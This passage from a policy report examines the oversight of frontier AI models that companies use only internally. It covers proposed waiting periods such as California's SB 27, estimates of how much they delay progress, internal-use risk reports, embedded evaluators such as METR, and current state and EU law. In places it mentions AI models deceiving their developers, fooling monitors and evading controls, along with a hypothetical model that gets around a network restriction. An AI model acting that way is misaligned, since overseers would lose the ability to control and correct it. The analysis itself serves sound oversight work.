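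*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. The company would take checkpoints throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version the company is running without having a copy of the model. For a set period after sending a hash, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for instance if the company needed a newly corrected model to stop a harmful one.

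The company could keep training the model during the wait. The scheme allows this because a ban on training would encourage developers to test fewer checkpoints. A ban would also let unused research ideas pile up, so the next model might be a bigger jump.

California may become the first place to require a waiting period. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. During the wait, they could keep training and evaluating a new model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. They could not use it to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve how they design or train models. The bill doesn't yet specify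 how long the wait would last.

| Proposal | Length | When the wait starts | Uses allowed during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Anything except making future frontier models more capable |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Anything except research to make future models more capable |
| annawang's scheme | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When the auditor receives the hash | Safety testing and further training |
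| SB 27 | Not yet set | When the weights last changed | Training, evaluation, sale to customers, safety and security |

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies SB 27 would restrict, who welcomed the bill, though one had mixed feelings about its separate limit on computing power for research. Mowshowitz also endorsed the bill, but would have worried a year earlier that officials might apply it badly or too aggressively.

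Congress could still override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft federal law would block state rules on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

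### More time to test, but not necessarily a smaller gap

Two months would allow much more thorough testing than Mythos Preview's 24-hour review. But extra time alone may not be enough, since that model's worst behaviour appeared only in ordinary internal use. Annawang's scheme would limit the company to safety testing, which would give it fewer chances to see such behaviour. Amodei's version lets staff use the model for other work, and SB 27 lets customers use it, so both could reveal more faults before the company uses the model for AI research.

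Problems that take longer to appear may need a longer wait. The scheme's examples are faults involving large groups of agents, very long tasks and memory. These faults are one reason to increase the scheme's number of waiting days over time.

A fixed waiting period also ends on schedule regardless of what the tests find. A rule could instead require the company to meet some condition before using the model internally, but someone would then have to decide whether it had. Amodei's proposals would let the government block internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects the judgements to be disputed, because the science of assessing such risks is still poor.

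Like Patel's 90-day rule, the wait would do little to prevent theft of the weights or accidents during testing.

A waiting period doesn't require a company to release anything, so the company could give a model to its research teams after 60 days and never release it to the public. This is the main difference from a limit on the internal-public gap. If the wait slows progress, the public will be less far behind for any given delay in release. But if the company also delays release by the length of the wait, the gap may stay about the same.

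SB 27 could reverse the gap for AI research. A company could sell a new model on the day it finished training, while its own researchers had to keep using the previous one. The company would have a commercial reason to sell it that early, since sales would be one of the few ways to benefit from the model during the wait. Patel's amendment goes further by starting the wait at public release.

A waiting period could make a model card more useful by giving outsiders time to read it before the research begins. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card 42 days after its staff first received the model, so a 60-day wait from that date would have given outsiders 18 days with the card, while a 14-day wait would have ended four weeks before it was published. But the company could publish later if it had to wait longer, so a rule meant to inform outsiders would need a separate deadline for the card.

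### How long would it delay more capable AI?

A 60-day wait would delay a company's research by less than 60 days for each new model, because the older models are still useful.

Let L be the length of the wait, R₁ the research speed-up from the older model and R₂ the speed-up from the new one. During the wait, the company does an amount of work equal to L × R₁. The new model would have helped it do the same work in L × R₁/R₂. The time lost is therefore:

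delay = L × (1 − R₁/R₂)

In the earlier example, a company's research speed-up rises from 1.5 to 2 and then to 4 over three generations, which take 17 months in total. A two-month wait before using each new model for research adds half a month when the speed-up would have risen to 2, and a month when it would have risen to 4. The three generations then take 18.5 months.

If the new model is only slightly better at research than the old one, the wait delays progress very little. But these small delays add up, and over enough generations the total can exceed the length of a single wait. The simple formula no longer applies once the company can develop a generation in less time than the wait. New models then queue up and researchers have to use models from two or more generations back, so the rule has a stronger effect.

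Published estimates fit this pattern. Lifland and Gould and Bostock both used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, but measured the delay to different milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

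Lifland estimated the delays in the first two columns, and Gould and Bostock estimated those in the last. Full automation here means a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The estimates differ mainly because the later milestones allow more time for the delays to build up. A mistake in the shared forecasting model would affect all the estimates, so they don't confirm each other.

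In Gould and Bostock's analysis, a longer wait delays superintelligence further, but less than proportionally. The 14-day wait delays it by 2.6 times the length of the wait, and the 60-day wait by 2.1 times. One would expect diminishing returns, because researchers can always use at least today's models, however long the wait.

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the assumptions behind the 60-to-90-day estimates are generous. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei proposed covering only significantly more capable models, which might let a company make many small improvements without ever triggering a wait. The hash scheme avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements eventually add up to a difference large enough to trigger a new one.

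The forecasting model also assumes that AI research will accelerate very quickly. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the model and assumed that AI would improve more slowly at judging whether a result has real value outside the experiment. That moved the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Changing one disputed assumption therefore delayed the date by 20 months, far more than any of these waiting periods would.

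The size of the effect also depends on how much AI is helping now. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half after allowing for growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for research. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, a share below half would mean that AI speeds up research by a factor of less than about 1.33, compared with about 1.7 on METR's figures. At the lower share, going without the newest model for a few weeks would slow research less, and limiting computing power would look more attractive.

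### Is that enough to be worth doing?

Amodei argued in his September essay that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland calls a wait of 60 to 90 days a good first step but wants a longer one, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, compares Anthropic's offer to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

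A waiting period could have benefits beyond delaying superintelligence. A company that spends 60 days testing every major model could prevent serious harm even if this delayed superintelligence by only four months. The tests would have to find the important faults, and the company would have to fix them before using the model for research. Lifland also values the 14-day experiment as practice. A company that has tried a short wait will know which tools it must restrict and where staff need exceptions.

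Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run probably has less effect than a 14-day wait would. Research continues during the delay, so Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps slightly more. The 14-day wait would apply again with each new model.

A cap on research computing could have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64%. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect once AI does most of the research, so elifland and romeo would ideally combine them, as SB 27 does. They would accept either one alone if it were much easier to pass.

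### How could a company get around the rule?

SB 27's waiting period covers only models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Training methods keep improving, so a new model just below that threshold might be better than a much larger one from several months earlier. Lifland and colleagues think this is probably already possible. A company could then do its research with new models below the threshold, and the waiting period would have little effect on it. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for these smaller models. A rule could instead limit researchers to models no more capable than those the company had several months ago, whatever their size, but this would require a good measure of capability.

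A law also has to define research use, which Dean and Larsen (2026) admit is hard to do precisely. Their full proposal, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, counts any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. That would close an obvious loophole, but it could stop researchers from using the newest model for useful safety work.

SB 27 allows safety and security work during the wait. Forbidding it would be foolish, since the newest model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. But a better method of making a model follow instructions could also make it a better research assistant. In a related proposal on computing power set aside for safety, *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company would be less likely to disguise valuable research as safety work if its rivals could read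 it. Some security research would have to stay private, and auditors would still need to check it.

Companies might also outsource the research. SB 27 lets a large developer sell its newest model to a startup, which can use it for AI research without waiting. Lifland and colleagues worry that the large developer would then get the results, perhaps through a purchase or partnership. The ban on using a new model's output to improve training might cover some of this, but it would be hard to show where an idea came from after a startup had developed it further.

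#### Competitors who don't wait

A company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage. It may tolerate a 14-day wait but would find 90 days much harder. Amodei hopes competitors will copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. A law is more dependable because every large developer it covers has to wait.

California's law wouldn't bind companies in China that don't operate in California. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not being a few months ahead in research. More chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so this advantage should matter more as AI improves. But Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States couldn't, or if American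 export controls failed.

Slowing American companies would probably also slow Chinese ones somewhat, since they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. This makes a wait of a few months easier to defend, but it wouldn't make a wait of many years safe. Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

#### Checking that the company waits

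The hash shows which checkpoint the auditor knows about and when its wait began, but a company could run a copy on chips the auditor can't see. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing a delay to internal use requires an independently checked account of how the company uses its computing power, even though the rule itself doesn't limit computing.

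Dean and Larsen describe what such an account might contain. For each internal use of a model, the company would log the user, the model, the chips, the time, and any research jobs the model started. An auditor could search the logs for research jobs started by a model still in its waiting period. Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging would withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but they believe extra checks could limit the error in measuring computing use to about 6%. An error of that size might be acceptable for a cap on computing power, but it is more worrying for a waiting period, because even a small share of a large company's chips can run a great many agents.

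SB 27 has weaker checks at first. According to Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, the regulator could not audit companies itself. Independent verification of companies' reports on computing use would begin in October 2028, 18 months after the waiting period took effect. The state attorney general could seek a court order or fines. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is May 2027, 17 months before the independent checks would start.

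## What could companies report about models they have not released?

A waiting period restricts what a company does with a new model, but outsiders may still learn nothing about the model. A company could instead report on its unreleased models in an internal-use risk report written for the public, a regulator or both. Anthropic did a little of this when it disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report. The timing of these reports matters a good deal, because most of a model's internal use can happen within a few months.

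### When should a report be due?

The earliest sensible deadline for a report is just before staff start using the model. Maheshwari and colleagues propose something close to this in their guide for IAPS. They want companies to write a report arguing that a model is safe to deploy whenever they internally deploy one that is substantially more capable or riskier. Requiring the report first gives people outside the company a chance to object before the risk begins.

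But the report would then hold up work that staff are impatient to start, so the pressure to rush it could be greater than before a public launch. Companies would also resist describing models they haven't announced, especially if their competitors didn't have to. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies keep training and redeploying their internal systems, so it may be unclear when internal use of a new model begins and a report is due.

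A company could instead have a month after each public release to publish its report. The launch could go ahead without the report, and staff would have time to write it properly. This deadline would still leave out any model the company never releases.

Quarterly reports would also cover unreleased models. No launch or research project has to wait for a quarterly report, so staff have less reason to cut corners. The dates are fixed, so a regulator can easily tell whether a company has missed one.

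The drawback is that a new model may be at work for months before the next report. In the meantime, outsiders have to treat the results for older models as evidence about the newer one. This is reasonable if progress is fairly slow and smooth, and if the company's safeguards have a buffer. Let T be the time between reports, d the time it takes to write one, v the rate of progress and B the buffer. Just before a new report appears, the latest published facts are T + d old, so the safeguards are still adequate if:

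v × (T + d) ≤ B

The 7-point buffer from the earlier example covers six months of progress at the old rate of 14 points a year. If a quarterly report takes a month to write, the facts in the latest report are at most four months old before the next one comes out, and the models can improve by about 4.7 points in that time. At twice the old rate they improve by 9.3 points, which is more than the buffer, so the company would need to report every two months. At four times the old rate, it would need to report every two weeks, even though each report would still take a month to write.

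If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, quarterly reports may therefore already be too infrequent there. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old rate, they would still be barely adequate. Anthropic could also keep a quarterly schedule by building stronger safeguards. If progress became much faster or came in large jumps, no practical schedule would be frequent enough, and it would be worth rushing to produce a report before internal use.

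A rule could also cover only internal models that are well ahead of public ones. Once staff had used such a model for, say, two months, the company would have to describe it in its next quarterly report. The rule might apply only above some absolute level of capability, to exempt companies whose models aren't very dangerous. It could also let companies delay publication by a few months so that they didn't have to reveal a coming launch. But the rule would need a precise definition of "well ahead", because a company could stretch a vague one without obviously breaking the rule.

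Charnock and colleagues would combine two of these triggers, which seems the best option for now. A company would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came first. They also cite the IAPS guide's suggestion that a report should be longer when capability or risk has risen more, so a company could mostly reaffirm its previous report if little had changed. They acknowledge that frequent changes might lead to rushed reports. The company would also have to decide for itself which changes are significant, but the 90-day limit means that a bad decision can't keep a model hidden for long.

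### One model under each rule

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 February, and it scores 8 points higher than any model the company has released. In March, it gets around a network restriction to finish a task. In May, it generates much of the training data for its successor. The company stops using it on 30 June and never releases it. Quarterly reports come out 30 days after each quarter ends.

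| When a report is due | First report | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Late January | Test results and planned safeguards, but nothing about March or May |
| After a significant change, or every 90 days | Early February | The same at first, then the March incident by early May |
| Every quarter | 30 April | The model's abilities and the March incident, then the May work on 30 July |
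| When a model is well ahead and staff have used it for two months | 30 April, or 30 July with a three-month delay | Much the same as a quarterly report, or nothing if the company says the lead is too small |
| Within a month of public release | Never | Nothing, unless the successor's model card mentions it |

The earliest report would contain the least information about how the model behaves in real work. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, did not cover the model's worst behaviour, which appeared only afterwards.

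Under the quarterly rule, the delay depends partly on when in the quarter staff start using the model. Outsiders would have waited four months to hear of it if staff had started on 1 January, but only one month if they had started on 31 March. Either way, the public would learn about the training data at the end of July, by which time the company might already have trained the successor on it. A private warning to a regulator in May could be more useful.

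### What should the report say?

Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosure, starting with capabilities. A company would explain how its internal models are related to its public ones and where the internal models are clearly better. It would report scores on tests such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which uses long software engineering tasks. It would also disclose what share of its internal AI use goes to the models that do its most sensitive work. A rising share might be a warning sign to outsiders that the company was automating its research. Knowing how the models are related would help outsiders trace a fault from one generation to the next.

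These disclosures could also reveal a new training run to rivals long before release, or prompt them to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing rounded or relative figures and delaying some of the details. They also warn that the best models may be close to the maximum score on both tests, so a rule that named particular tests could soon become outdated.

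For usage, a company would list the kinds of work its models do, how long they run without a person steering them, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. That share is particularly useful because review is one of the main ways to stop a fault from reaching the next model, but a company might be embarrassed to publish it if it is low. Listing the tasks in detail might give competitors ideas, but a general description is probably harmless. OpenAI, for example, has already said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models.

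For safety mitigations, the company would describe its monitoring, its logs and the points at which a person must approve an action. It would also say whether it had tried to make the model fool its monitors, and how often the model could tell that it was being tested. Outside experts who get this information can find weaknesses. British and American government testers had access to non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and the companies used the flaws the testers found to strengthen the filters. But attackers or a misaligned model that read the report could use the same information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can safely publish most of what they do to train good behaviour, but should be more careful about describing the systems that catch bad behaviour.

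The last category is governance, which covers who may use the models, which uses are forbidden, which model behaviours the company looks for, and what it would do if it found them. A company might, for instance, forbid a model to change its own weights. The number of people with access matters because some fear that a few insiders could use a powerful model to seize control. One risk of these disclosures is that a company may investigate itself less thoroughly if it has to publish whatever it finds. Another is that it may use a competitor's weaker rules as an excuse not to improve its own.

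If the full list is too much, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

- how internal models differ from public ones
- which safeguards apply to them
- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how much of the work on training software a human expert reviews.

The IAPS guide pairs each of its two threat vectors with each of its three risk factors and suggests indicators to report for each combination. A company can generally limit its report to its most capable or riskiest internal model, which should save a lot of work. The guide also asks for an argument, which is useful because a company could answer every question truthfully without explaining why it thinks the risk is acceptable.

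### What should stay private?

Both proposals would give the public a summary and a regulator the details. They don't draw an exact line, but a reasonable division based on them might look like this:

| Category | Public report | Regulator or trusted evaluator only |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Main differences from public models, test scores | Detailed computing use, unannounced training runs |
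| Usage | General kinds of work | Specific training processes, degree of autonomy, share of changes reviewed |
| Safety mitigations | Types of safeguard, how the company trains good behaviour | How the monitors work, unfixed weaknesses |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, how staff can raise concerns | Detailed access lists, most insider-threat indicators |

Charnock and colleagues include the share of changes that experts review among their four priorities, but suggest that it may belong in a private report because it could reveal gaps in oversight. The public has a strong interest in those gaps, so a company could at least publish a broad range, such as "less than a quarter".

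Keeping evidence private also makes it harder for others to learn from it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, judge evaluators' work and help set safety standards.

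A public summary can be technically accurate and still mislead. Anthropic's public August report put its research speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR used the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could notice this because it had both versions, so a regulator should get both too.

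### Who could check the reports?

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find it hard to verify a report about models they can't use. They still think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since the record only helps if contrary evidence comes out, and for an unreleased model, most of that evidence is inside the company.

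#### Embedded evaluators

Companies could also let outside evaluators work inside them. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

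Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

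Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of the company's research speed-up, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own test scores.

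In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges notes that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

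METR's findings since then weaken the charge that it can't be independent. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold that the company said it had not reached. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic could end this arrangement if it became inconvenient. A law could fix that, and in November Amodei included embedded evaluators among the principles he wanted in legislation.

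#### Assessments, audits and whistleblowers

Evaluators who don't work permanently inside a company can still assess it as a whole from time to time, as METR did with four companies in early 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators examine a company's internal incidents (including whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour), assess whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and estimate how much AI is speeding up research. Such assessments make it possible to compare companies and don't depend on releases, but they take time. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the mid-July date of the models it covered.

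An audit could be limited to checking whether the company has sensible rules about when to test its models and publish results, and whether it follows them. Cotra warns that AI companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. An auditor would struggle to verify "we monitor our agents carefully", but could check a claim that experts review 40% of changes to the training software. Specific reporting requirements would therefore also make audits more useful.

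Employees may notice problems that neither auditors nor evaluators know to ask about, such as a model missing from the company's list. They need a safe way to report these problems, preferably to someone outside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies describe their channels for raising concerns, as OpenAI already does. Whistleblowing is a useful backup, but a regulator can't rely on an employee coming forward every quarter.

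### What would all this cost?

Sharing a company's secrets with more people gives thieves more places to try to steal them. In an August update on its own security, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

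METR (2026) says it already restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it using codenames. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

Charnock and colleagues expect companies to do most of the work at the start, when staff have to list all the internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports should take less work because they can reuse existing test results and safety documents. The paper does not estimate the hours or money required.

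Outside checking may be harder to expand. Bot Mutiny reported the staff time for METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic. At that rate, similar studies of four companies every quarter would occupy about ten people for almost the whole year. That would cover only one of METR's three parts. If each of the other two took as much work, all three would need about thirty people.

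## What does the law require for models used only internally?

California has required large AI companies to report on internal use since January 2026, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU's rules probably cover some internal use as well. But the two states' reports are confidential summaries that each company writes about itself, so the public learns very little from them.

### California

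California's law is *SB 53* (2025), which is separate from SB 27, the proposed waiting period. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

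Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company doesn't deploy a model by letting its own staff use it, or by giving it to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it. Giving a model to selected customers is deployment, so a release like that of Mythos Preview would qualify even though the public couldn't use it.

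A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card that contains all this is enough. A company doesn't have to publish a report for a model that only its staff use.

Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". If the company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

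The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to an internal-use risk report, but they are much less detailed than the reports Charnock and colleagues propose. The law doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a company may not have to name the model, give test scores or describe the work the model does. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries, and it doesn't give the office power to stop a company using a model.

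The definition of catastrophic risk may also exclude some risks from internal models. It covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. But the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight. A research model that speeds up the development of its successor, or passes a fault on to it, might cause harm only through that later model. A regulator could argue that the first model "materially contributed" to the harm, but a company could reasonably read the definition more narrowly and leave research speed-up out of its summaries.

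Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents count only if somebody has already suffered harm. For example, a company wouldn't have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights as an incident if nobody was hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so whether OpenAI had to report it under this definition would depend on how far its agents had deceived the company.

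SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who noticed an undeclared model while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Because of the revenue threshold, a company that sells nothing could train a frontier model with investors' money without having to send the state any internal-use summaries. Safe Superintelligence, which plans no products before superintelligence, might be in this position if it reached the computing threshold. It would still have to report critical incidents.

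### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became very similar to California's law through amendments signed in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

New York's act still differs from California's. It allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires large developers to register with the state. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model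 that staff use only in San Francisco might therefore fall outside it.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which sets out in more detail how to comply.

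The Act's duties for models begin when a company places a model "on the market", which may include some internal use. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software and tools around it. A company can put a system "into service" for its own use. If it builds its own model into such a system, the model should count as being on the market, according to Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act.

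*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that this would bring most internal models used for real work under the Act, because staff normally use them through tools connected to the company's computers. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but the paper argues that speeding up commercial AI development shouldn't qualify. That seems a fair reading, but the exemption's boundaries are untested. Coverage also depends on the company using the system in the EU, so a developer whose researchers all work in California could dispute it.

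The Code requires its signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. The detailed Model Report, with test results and a description of the model's capabilities, is due only when the model goes on the market. European regulators should get this report for an internal model too if Recital 97 applies; otherwise, they mostly get the company's general safety framework.

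| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ operations |
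| What counts as release | Making the model available to a third party | The same | Placing it on the market, possibly including own use |
| Duties that begin at release | Public transparency report | The same | Detailed Model Report |
| Duties that cover internal use | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | The same, plus registration of the developer | Framework, risk assessment, serious incident reports |
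| Who receives the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU regulators |

### Can "deploy" mean internal use?

Before either state passed its law, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, looking for wording that might already cover internal models. They found that in most of the texts "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

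This might let a regulator whose law leaves the word vague act without waiting for new legislation. But a company could argue for the narrower meaning, so a possible interpretation is much weaker than a clear legal duty.

California and New York have since ruled out the broader meaning in their own laws by defining deployment as access for third parties. Where these laws cover internal use, they name it separately. This leaves less room for dispute, but it also means that the duties attached to the word "deploy", including the public report, don't apply to a model used only internally.

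### Have later changes closed the gaps?

In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identified three weaknesses in these laws and in a proposed federal law. All three remain, though New York has partly addressed one.

The first is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can decide for itself when a research experiment has become something its staff rely on. New York's Department of Financial Services could use its broad rulemaking authority to supply a definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers by January 2027 and every year after that, but the law doesn't require it to review "deploy" or "extensively".

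Another weakness is that the laws rely on periodic checks, while companies change their internal models all the time. A model that a company assesses in January might receive new training and new tools every week in February. Each change may be too small to count as significant under the company's own criteria, even if together the changes make the model much more capable. Quarterly summaries limit how long this can go on, but California's "reasonable schedule" option could allow longer gaps. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, even three months may be too long. The EU's approach is better in principle, because new tools or more computing power can trigger an update, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

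The third is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. An official can't ask for records about a model without knowing that it exists, and outsiders have no products or customer complaints to alert them. New York's registration requirement will give officials a list of large developers, but not of their internal models. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team a week later. Neither state has an independent way to check whether a company's summary is accurate. California penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, but someone would first have to find out that a statement was false or misleading.

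### What would happen with a model that is never sold?

The example here is the hypothetical model from the comparison of reporting rules, which staff used from February to June and the company never released. We assume that this happens in 2027, at a large developer with offices in California and New York, and that the model is above the computing threshold.

The public might learn nothing about it. People could read the company's framework, which describes its general approach to internal use, but the company wouldn't have to publish a transparency report. If the March incident, in which the model got around a network restriction, were serious enough to report, California might include it in the annual summary it has to publish from 2027, but without identifying the company or model.

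The two states would know somewhat more. On a quarterly schedule, they would probably receive one summary in spring and another in summer, after the company had retired the model. Both summaries would cover whatever the company's own assessments had found about catastrophic risk. The company would have to report the March incident separately only if it met the narrow definition, for instance if the model had deceived its developer about its actions and this showed a materially higher risk. Neither state specifically requires a company to report that one model is producing training data for the next.

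European regulators might receive a full Model Report or only the general framework, depending on where staff used the model and whether Recital 97 applied.

Companies sometimes tell the public more than the law requires. For example, Anthropic publicly disclosed Model 2, though SB 53 didn't require it to. But a company with something to hide could say nothing about such a model and still comply.

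### Proposals for stronger rules

Amodei's November proposals would cover internal models directly. As Lifland quotes them, a company would have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. In addition to the embedded evaluators and the waiting period, the proposals include testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations.

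In the example, the company would have written one assessment when training began and another when staff started using the model on 1 February. It would also have had to tell the public about the March incident if it counted as serious. That would be a large improvement on current law, although the quoted proposal wouldn't require companies to publish the assessments.

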